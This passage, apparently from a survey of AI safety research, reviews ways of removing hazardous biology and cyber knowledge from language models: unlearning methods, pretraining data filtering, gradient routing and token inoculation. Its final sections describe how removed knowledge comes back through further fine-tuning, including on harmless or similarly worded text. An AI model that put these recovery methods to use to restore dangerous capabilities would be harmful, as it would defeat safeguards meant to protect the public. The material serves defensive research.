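The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are perpendicular, at which point training stops pushing them apart. A retain loss like RMU's keeps the activations on harmless conversations in place, and its weight increases during training. The method doesn't need a list of possible attacks because it acts on the model's internal state while the model is writing the reply, whatever the prompt.

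Making a model break off a harmful reply is different from removing the facts behind it. MLP Breaking uses a very similar loss for unlearning, applied to the outputs of the feed-forward layers (MLPs), where some researchers believe models store facts. Xiao and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B it reduced accuracy on cybersecurity from 57.6% to 27.3%, slightly lower than with RMU, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 points, compared with 12 for RMU.

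Latent adversarial training prepares the model for attacks by simulating them inside the network. In each round, an inner search looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ to the activations that does most to bring back the unwanted behaviour. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\left(\theta;\ x,\ h+\delta\right)\right]$$

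Here $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the unwanted behaviour returns, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Disturbing the activations directly lets the search reach internal states that no one has yet found a prompt for. Developers can add this procedure to other unlearning methods, including RMU, to make the forgetting more robust to interference. The model is trained to resist only disturbances up to size $\epsilon$, so the procedure does not guarantee resistance to larger ones or to changes to the weights.

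### Using the curvature

The methods above balance forgetting against retention by adding two losses, whose relative weight has to be tuned. For CUT, Li and colleagues set this weight, $\alpha$, to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. Curvature-based methods estimate how much each possible change to the model's parameters would disturb its handling of ordinary text, then choose changes that cause a lot of forgetting with little disturbance.

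McKinney and colleagues call their version K-FADE. They measure disturbance with KL divergence, which is zero when the old and new models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the average divergence on the retain set is roughly

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

where the matrix $G$ contains the curvature, or how sharply the model's outputs respond to each combination of weight changes. If $g$ is the direction that most reduces the probability of hazardous text, the best direction for a given amount of disturbance is $G^{-1}g$.

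For example, suppose a model has two weights. Changing either would help equally with forgetting, so $g = (1, 1)$, but changing the first disturbs ordinary text a hundred times as much as changing the second. The step $G^{-1}g$ is then $(0.01, 1)$, so nearly all the change goes into the second weight.

$G$ is difficult to use because it has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is almost $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Some earlier methods kept only the diagonal and so ignored interactions between weights. K-FADE uses the K-FAC approximation, which treats layers as independent and represents each with two much smaller matrices. In McKinney and colleagues' tests, diagonal methods did considerably more damage for the same amount of forgetting.

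K-FADE took eight large steps on Zephyr-7B, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, and changed only feed-forward layers 3 to 6. McKinney and colleagues compared it with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to give harmless, fluent replies about the forgotten subject. The last column is the average divergence from the original model on 30,000 everyday instructions.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
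|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

RMU, ELM and K-FADE remove about the same amount of hazardous knowledge as measured by WMDP, and K-FADE changes everyday behaviour least. RMU and K-FADE leave most replies unchanged but make the model produce gibberish on a small set of topics, such as viruses and hacking. ELM changes almost every reply a little and seems to harm programming, since the model could give irrelevant answers even about simple C programs.

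### Low scores and remaining knowledge

Each of these methods optimises something easier to measure than the knowledge itself. Gradient ascent, NPO and K-FADE lower the probabilities of particular texts. RMU and circuit breaking move activations, and latent adversarial training makes either kind of change harder to undo. Xiao and colleagues describe the ideal as weights that share almost no information with the forget set. None of the losses includes a measure of this shared information, which would be very hard to compute for a large model.

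RMU changes three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers are still there. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B mainly along the few directions in which they vary most.

One way to test unlearning is to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. Such a model is hard to train for WMDP because the relevant texts are scattered through the pretraining data, but the TOFU benchmark makes it possible. Researchers fine-tune one model on facts about invented authors, and a second model on the same facts with some of those authors left out. On one standard measure, answers from the model unlearned with K-FADE were statistically hard to distinguish from the second model's, but the text still differed. When asked what genre one forgotten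 author writes in, the second model confidently guessed horror, while the K-FADE model produced a string of broken names.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject guesses, usually in fluent English. A model trained with RMU instead produces gibberish about viruses, which suggests that it still detects the subject in some form, since it fails only there. A multiple-choice exam can't reveal this, because garbled activations and missing knowledge both give a score near 25%.

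McKinney and colleagues argue that pushing a model towards random guessing on WMDP is a poor proxy for the quality of unlearning. They prefer to measure how much a method disrupts other abilities and how well its effects survive a limited amount of further training. They tested three methods on WMDP, including their own, K-FADE, and none had effects that survived this training. A developer who keeps control of the weights can partly compensate by saving the K-FADE update and adding it again after each round of fine-tuning. In their tests, this lowered the WMDP biology score again even when the fine-tuning had used the forget set.

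## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during pretraining

Filtering pretraining data avoids having to remove knowledge after it has spread through a model's weights. But the developer must decide what counts as hazardous before training starts, search hundreds of millions of documents for it, and train a new model from scratch if the definition changes.

Filtering also allows cleaner experiments. Researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered, then compare them to see how a model behaves when it has not seen the removed text.

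### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology text in two stages, so that the second, which takes more compute, had to check only a small share of the documents. They first had the language model Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from the 24,453 documents in the biology forget set that accompanies the WMDP exam. A program then checked every document in the training corpus against the list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main corpus, were kept without further checks.

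The rest went to a small text classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. A classifier takes context into account, so it can let through a document that uses a word such as "pathogen" harmlessly. Running it used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the language model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

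The strict filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the keyword list catches. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of the annealing corpus, a smaller collection rich in instructional and specialist text that the model sees at the end of pretraining. The looser filter treated the main corpus the same way but used the classifier for the annealing corpus, where it removed 4.96%.

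Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering removed some of the text, so the filtered models trained on a small part of the rest twice to reach the same total.

Both filters removed about half of the above-chance accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. On the cloze version, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on general tests (MMLU outside biology, common-sense reasoning and text comprehension).

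Circuit breaking, applied to an unfiltered model for comparison, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze questions. Putting 16 solved example questions in the prompt recovered more hazardous knowledge from the filtered models, while attack strings found by automated search recovered more from the circuit-broken ones. A model with both protections resisted the example questions well and did about as well as before on the other tests. The filtered models also withstood further training on hazardous text for much longer, but could still use such text when it was in the prompt.

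These were weak models by the standards of 2025. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and other open models of similar size are generally more capable. Filtering may be easier when a model would learn little hazardous knowledge without it.

The strict filter also removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology filter has a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, meaning it catches nearly all of its target documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text.

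### Anthropic's 33% reduction

In August 2025 several leading developers had said that they filtered their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. Anthropic published an account of its own experiments that month, in which Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

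- **Fine-tuned classifier.** A small language model learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless.
- **Prompted classifier.** A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges each document against written rules. The team tried two sets of rules.
- **Holdout loss.** One model has seen harmful text and another has not. If the first finds a document much easier to predict than the second does, the document is probably harmful.
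- **Word statistics.** A very cheap classifier looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- **Name matching.** A program counts how densely a document mentions names from a list of sensitive entities.

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version without safety training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one with 0.94. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team relied on the small model.

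They also tried using the small classifier first and the large one to check its decisions. The resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering, even though the second check should have improved the filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. If so, a high F1 score on synthetic text is weak evidence that a classifier will filter well, and only a full training run can show whether it does.

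With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% that Chen and colleagues report is the fall in the chance-corrected score:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Without the correction for chance, accuracy fell by less than 9% of its original value. Neither number is misleading, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove. Chen and colleagues report a margin of ±0.4 points for each accuracy. If those margins are independent standard errors, the 33% reduction has a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points.

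At the chosen threshold, the team saw no significant drop in general ability on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU, including MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which an overly broad filter would be most likely to affect. The team replaced the filtered documents with harmless ones from a larger pool, so both models in each comparison trained on the same number of documents.

### Filtering single tokens

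When only one paragraph of a document is hazardous, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the harmless text or keep the hazardous paragraph. Even a short passage can be enough to teach a model something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They proposed filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

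They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as a stand-in. The aim was a model that is ignorant of medicine but good at everything else, including biology, which is close enough to medicine to reveal careless filtering. They tried two versions of token filtering:

- **Loss masking.** The model sees the medical token as part of the text, but training does not reward it for predicting that token.
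- **Removal.** A placeholder replaces the medical token, so the model never sees it at all.

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and labelling millions of tokens by hand would be impractical. Rathi and Radford instead used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which a person or another model can describe in words. They selected about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it would cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".

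These labels were too expensive to produce for the full corpus, so Rathi and Radford used them to train a much cheaper classifier on top of a small language model with 224 million weights. The small model processes text in both directions, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on the words after it as well as those before it. Half of its training data was medical research text. On held-out web documents, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 against the original labels.

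Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights, varying the share of tokens that each filter removed between 3% and 50%. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams after either kind of filtering. These models kept their scores in science and other subjects, apart from a slight fall in biology after token filtering.

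The methods differed more clearly when the models had to write answers to common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but wrong, as one would expect from a model that lacks the knowledge.

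### Compute slowdown

Exam scores are hard to compare across models of different sizes, so Rathi and Radford also measured how much training the filter had wasted, in effect, on the unwanted subject. They call this the compute slowdown. It starts from the loss on medical text, which measures how badly a model predicts that text, token by token. They trained a series of unfiltered models with increasing amounts of computing power and recorded how the loss fell. For each filtered model, they then found how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

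$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{base}}(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the filtered model, $\ell$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_{\text{base}}(\ell)$ is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The token-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power.

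A ratio of 7,000 to 30 makes the difference between the methods look larger than it is, because loss falls very slowly as computing power increases. Shilov and colleagues, who use a similar measure, describe the relationship as

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the unfiltered models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.1. A slowdown of 30 then means that the medical loss is 1.4 times as high as it would have been without filtering, and a slowdown of 7,000 means that it is 2.4 times as high. Token filtering is still clearly better, but nobody should conclude that it removes 200 times as much knowledge.

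The figure of 7,000 also seems to lie outside the range of models that Rathi and Radford trained. With their training recipe, computing power grows roughly with the square of model size, so their smallest model, at 61 million weights, would have used about 1/870 as much as their largest. They would have had to extrapolate below that model to reach 7,000, so the figure is better read as "well over several hundred".

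Filtering became more effective with each increase in model size, widening the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Token filtering beat document filtering at every size. The trend is encouraging for larger models, although even the largest model tested is far smaller than those developers worry about.

### Mislabelled text and larger models

Every classifier makes mistakes. If a filter flags harmless text, the model loses some useful training data, and if it misses hazardous text, the model can learn what the filter was supposed to withhold.

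To test how much labeling errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels from their best classifier and trained new models on the result. That classifier already disagreed with about 11% of the original token labels. The first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and later ones made little difference. So the last few percentage points of accuracy matter a lot, and they are also the hardest to gain.

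A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to flag anything remotely suspicious. This removes nearly all of the hazardous text, along with plenty of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this harmed larger models less, since they could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. Performance on everything else was still somewhat worse.

They also found that a token classifier can learn from crude labels. Giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document made the resulting filter only slightly worse. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels did better than its teacher, whereas a document classifier trained the same way did worse. This could matter for weapons knowledge, where detailed labels require scarce experts.

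One worry about filtering is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to a certain model size and then less effective, because a very capable model can pick up a dangerous skill from the few passages that slipped through. Such a model might also work out missing facts from the related science it was allowed to learn, or find them with a search tool. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant malicious documents in a training corpus. The number of planted documents needed to affect a model stays roughly constant as models and their corpora grow. If hazardous text behaves like planted text, a filter that misses one hazardous document in a hundred becomes less adequate as the corpus grows, because it misses more documents in total.

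There is little direct evidence on either side. O'Brien and colleagues tested one size, 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford measured their upward trend only up to 1.8 billion, and they want future experiments to go beyond 7 billion. They also note that a filter needs a classifier that understands the subject well, and that they had help from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no more capable model to rely on. However, they expect a very capable model that lacks stored knowledge to reason at length before it can answer a hazardous question, which would give a monitoring system more to detect.

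### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

If filtering will always miss some hazardous text, a developer could let the model learn from it but control where in the network that knowledge is stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a training method for this. Normally, each training example adjusts every weight in the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that a chosen kind of example changes only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer can delete that part and the knowledge in it.

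Shilov and colleagues developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small number of components in every layer for the unwanted subject and divide the training text into three groups, which the method treats differently:

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly about the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
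| Clearly about something else | Ordinary weights only | Ordinary weights only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |

The model learns to work without the reserved weights by predicting ordinary text without them. When training ends, the developer sets these weights to zero.

Selective gradient masking seems to improve on filtering most in how it handles mislabelled text, shown in the third row of the table. Text that a filter misses trains the whole model. With masking, the reserved weights already specialise in the unwanted subject, so they respond to missed text more strongly and absorb most of what it teaches. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly unlabelled examples would change each part of the network. Unwanted text mainly changed the reserved weights and other text mainly changed the ordinary ones, even though nothing in the test forced this split.

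To find out how much still leaks, they trained a model with 64 million weights on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. Then they hid a fifth of the Spanish text from the method, 144 million tokens, by leaving it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model understood Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

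$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

By the same definition, a filter that missed those tokens would leak 100%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues see the decline as a sign that the method will improve with scale. But the range of model sizes is very narrow, and Spanish is probably easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from harmless biology.

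Their second experiment was closer to the real problem. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. They compared selective gradient masking with two filters. A narrow one removed only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labels as biology, and a broad one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They converted each result to a compute penalty, the percentage of training that went to waste as far as a subject is concerned:

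| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A 95% compute penalty means a 20-fold slowdown and a 99% penalty means a 100-fold slowdown, so the gap in the biology column is larger than it looks and is sensitive to rounding. The negative penalties mean that the filtered models got better at other subjects, because the time saved went to training on extra text about those subjects.

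Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter did, but the model learned everything else a little less efficiently. Shilov and colleagues suspect that their experiments make filtering seem more effective than it would be in practice, because a small model learns little from the biology that a filter misses, whereas a leading model could learn a great deal from it. The models were also too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so the evidence consists of loss on Wikipedia text. Nobody has shown that selective gradient masking removes a dangerous ability from a large model.

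### One model for the public and one for researchers

Vaccine developers, clinicians and security teams need much of the knowledge that a filter removes. Chen and colleagues' filter did not lower scores on school and college chemistry and biology tests, but tests at that level would barely detect a loss of expert virology knowledge. To protect against misuse, a developer might have to remove related science too, and the broad Wikipedia filter shows how damaging that can be.

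Rathi and Radford suggest the same division that Li and colleagues proposed for unlearning, with a filtered version for the public and a fully informed one for approved users. Rathi and Radford report that most of the effect of filtering comes early, and infer that a developer could make the informed version by training the removed material back into the filtered one at reasonable cost, while an outsider would still find this expensive. Shilov and colleagues are less optimistic about adding knowledge late, and cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well from fine-tuning than from pretraining.

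Selective gradient masking could produce both versions from a single training run, because the model keeps its knowledge of biology until the developer deletes the reserved weights. Before deletion, a model trained with the standard method knew only as much biology as an ordinary model given 15% as much training, because biology text could update only a small part of the network. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change some shared weights too, the model learned biology much better and still lost most of that knowledge after deletion.

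O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the filtered model never learns the sensitive material but a trusted user's copy can look it up in a restricted database. Filtered models answer well when given the relevant text, which is useful here but is a weakness when attackers supply the text. The arrangement only works while the developer controls access to the model.

Checking who deserves access favours large laboratories, which can prove their credentials more easily than students, small clinics or volunteers who maintain widely used software. Someone could also steal the unfiltered version. Still, the schemes reduce the number of people who can reach the knowledge, which is valuable if most malicious users are members of the general public.

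Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is a poor fit for dual-use knowledge, because developers usually want to control what the model tells a given user rather than what it knows. They still prefer filtering for now because the safeguards developers add after training are easy to get around.

### Marking text instead of deleting it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) keep hazardous text in the training data. Their method, token inoculation, inserts a special marker before each hazardous sentence during a further round of pretraining. A scoring program classifies sentences as hazardous by comparing their wording with two sets of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and one about clinical care. In the main experiment, it marked about 40% of the sentences in WMDP's biology forget set.

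Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The developer's software controls the marker and leaves it out for public users, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

Lee and colleagues expected this to make refusals more precise. A model that learns only to refuse tends to refuse anything that sounds similar, including ordinary virology. If it has also learned the hazardous answers, it may be able to tell from the answer itself whether a question is dangerous. On Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights, they compared token inoculation with plain refusal training and with the unlearning method RMU. The second column below averages MMLU's questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science:

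| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Refusal training only | 1.9% | 47.9% |

The WMDP scores fall below 25% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so they don't show how much the model knows. In the multiple-choice test, the model that had only learned to refuse declined 97 of 166 virology questions, while the model with token inoculation declined 33. The advantage was less consistent on other models. On Llama 3.1-8B, token inoculation cut the WMDP score only to 30.2%, and the MMLU average fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

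They also tested whether knowing more makes refusals more precise. In fine-tuning, they varied the share of hazardous questions that came with a correct answer, from 30% to 100%. Models that knew more of the hazardous answers were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, but that the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They did not ask any model to separate dangerous medical questions from harmless ones.

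Written answers revealed another problem with unlearning. After RMU, Qwen2.5-14B answered most hazardous questions incorrectly and almost never refused. Yet at least one of three language models judging the answers found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of them, compared with 6.9% after token inoculation and 45.0% for the original model. A wrong answer can still contain something useful to an attacker, which a multiple-choice exam would not detect.

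Token inoculation leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, so it cannot support an inability argument. Lee and colleagues claim protection only for closed models, where the attacker sees only the output. The marker held up well in that setting, since users who typed it into their questions got slightly more refusals. But someone with the weights could insert the marker where the developer's software normally puts it.

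### The same tools for censorship

Pretraining filters can also be used to remove knowledge unrelated to weapons. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI alignment researchers are building tools, including pretraining filters, that governments and companies can use to control information. A state that wants a chatbot to know nothing about a massacre could filter the training data with keyword lists and classifiers, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

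They compare filtering with other ways to control a model. Filtering is the hardest to misuse, because it requires the whole pretraining pipeline and a great deal of computing power and expertise. It also removes information most thoroughly, since a model cannot reveal a historical event it never read about unless someone supplies the information. This makes filtering attractive to censors as well as to people trying to stop terrorists.

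As evidence that this already happens, Ball and Hackemann cite reporting from 2024 that Chinese AI companies filter out politically problematic text and build lists of forbidden keywords. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also compiled a "mainstream values corpus" of approved training text. Control over public text can also affect foreign models. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in Simplified Chinese, probably because censors had already filtered much of the Chinese text available for training.

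This evidence shows that censors filter training data, but not that safety research helped them. Keyword lists are old technology, and a government with power over AI companies doesn't need an academic paper to require them. Safety research on classifiers that recognise an idea or a viewpoint instead of a word could help censors more, and Ball and Hackemann note that better language models are making these classifiers more accessible. Token classifiers that need little compute, like Rathi and Radford's, would be especially useful to a censor for cutting single sentences from otherwise acceptable documents.

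Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they ask for a market with many competing models, better auditing, public education, and researchers who consider how others could misuse their methods. Auditing matters particularly for filtering because users can see a refusal but may not notice missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, sometimes gave confident false answers. An auditor would want to see what a developer had removed, but a collection of removed weapons text would also be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

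## How removed knowledge comes back

To recover knowledge that a developer removed from a model, someone can train the model further or supply the missing text while it runs. Further training has reversed almost every unlearning method researchers have tested it on, often quickly. It works far more slowly on models that never saw the text during pretraining. Supplying the text works on those models too, unless another safeguard blocks it.

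Both routes threaten the fifth premise of the inability argument, that the system will stay unable even as people modify it. Experiments with further training also help test the fourth premise, that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability a model has, because they show whether a model that fails an exam still has the answers in its weights.

### Asking about facts the retraining left out

Retraining an unlearned model on the facts it lost is a poor test of whether unlearning removed them, since any model can learn what it is shown. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem by dividing the forget set into two parts, T and V, chosen so that the facts in T give almost no information about the facts in V. One of their datasets lists 20th-century events with their dates, because learning the year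 of one event rarely helps anyone work out the year of another.

The test then has three steps:

1. Unlearn everything in T and V.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
3. Ask the model about V.

If the model now answers questions about V correctly, it can't have learned the answers from T, so they must have been in the weights all along. Unlearning had only made them hard to reach. If the model does no better on V than before, the information may be gone.

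Xiao and colleagues, who use the same test, report that the leading unlearning methods Deeb and Roger examined had recovery rates above 88%. Nearly everything the methods appeared to have removed was still there. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also found that forgotten material could return after further training, even on text that had little to do with it. O'Brien and colleagues list both papers among a larger group which showed that a few hundred training steps or fewer could undo the existing safeguards. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a small batch of text.)

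These results changed how researchers interpreted the earlier evidence for unlearning. A model could pass the probes and the prompt search that Li and colleagues had used to test RMU and still retain the hazardous knowledge.

The test can mislead when the facts are exam questions. Retraining on some of WMDP's questions could teach a model the exam's shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option, and raise its score on the others without any knowledge returning. One remedy is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge and see how much its score rises. Such models are expensive to make, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their filtered models could help researchers study unlearning methods.

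### Recovery after harmless training

More direct evidence that unlearning hides knowledge comes from training on text that doesn't contain it. McKinney and colleagues briefly fine-tuned versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU, ELM or their own method, K-FADE. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles returned the RMU and ELM models to their original scores on the WMDP biology exam. K-FADE held up best against these articles, but it failed when the text was harmless biology. A brief pass over general articles could hardly have taught a model expert virology, so that knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

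O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, which pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text away from its original direction. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but did not change their filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

This kind of recovery could also happen by accident. Companies routinely adapt open-weight models to their own documents, and a firm that did so with an unlearned model might bring back hazardous knowledge without noticing.

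Knowledge can also return in one field after training in another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Deeb and Roger made a model forget MMLU's business questions. Fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry undid the forgetting.

### Sentence form and topic

Researchers had assumed that training on harmless text restores the most removed knowledge when the text's topic is close to the forgotten one. The BLUR benchmark, published in 2025, seemed to confirm this. It sorted harmless training sets into three levels of relevance, and training on the most relevant set restored the most knowledge.

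Yoon and colleagues think the ranking came mostly from the way the benchmark was run. BLUR trained on each of the three sets for a fixed number of passes, so the larger sets produced more updates to the model's weights. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler restored the forgotten answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

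They then tried to find out what does matter, using TOFU's invented authors. The model had to forget ten authors, and the researchers tested whether training on harmless text let it produce their full names again. They compared two kinds of text. One had the same topic, with questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces and jobs but not their names. The other had the same form, with questions that asked for different authors' full names in nearly the same words as the test questions.

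Text of the same form restored the names much more effectively than text about the same authors under all three unlearning methods tested. In one setting with gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the forgotten text, questions about the same authors restored nothing even after many steps, while questions with the same wording restored names after a few. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest and was the most vulnerable, since text of the same form could restore them completely.

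Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the keyword that follows. They measured how badly the unlearned model predicted each part:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on that part of the answer, which is higher when the model assigns the words a lower probability. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Because the same template phrase appeared in every answer, the methods had mainly taught the model not to produce that phrase and had suppressed the names less. Any text that restored the template therefore gave the model a way to recover the names.

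If this is right, varying the wording should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set and repeated the unlearning with gradient ascent. The loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps no names came back during the retraining they tried. The model also forgot sooner, so it lost less of what it was supposed to keep. On a scale where 1 is best, its average score on the authors it should still know was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for ordinary unlearning.

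Facts about invented authors are a much easier target than weapons knowledge because they come from question-and-answer pairs in a few fixed patterns, whereas a model learns virology from thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages with no common template. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well paraphrasing would protect a biology model. It does suggest one reason why chemistry questions could restore business knowledge, which is that questions in the same exam have much the same form. This is also a problem for companies that offer fine-tuning, because they can refuse data on a forbidden topic but would find it much harder to refuse harmless data on the basis of its sentence structure.

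### Directions that are easy to restore

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. The activations in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B have thousands of dimensions, but most of the variation from one piece of text to another lies along a few directions, which they call dominant components. The remaining directions, the minor components, each account for a small share. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. To see what retraining restored, they computed a recovery ratio for each direction $\mathbf{v}_k$:

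$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle \mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_r,\ \mathbf{v}_k\rangle}{\langle \mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_o,\ \mathbf{v}_k\rangle}$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{h}_o$, $\mathbf{h}_u$ and $\mathbf{h}_r$ are the activations of the original, unlearned and retrained models. A ratio of 1 means that retraining completely reversed the change along that direction, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. The ratio was often above 0.9 for the dominant components and much lower for the minor ones.

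Their theoretical analysis, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose that retraining has restored 95% of the change along one direction, so the exponent is about −3. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03 and the restored share is about 3%.

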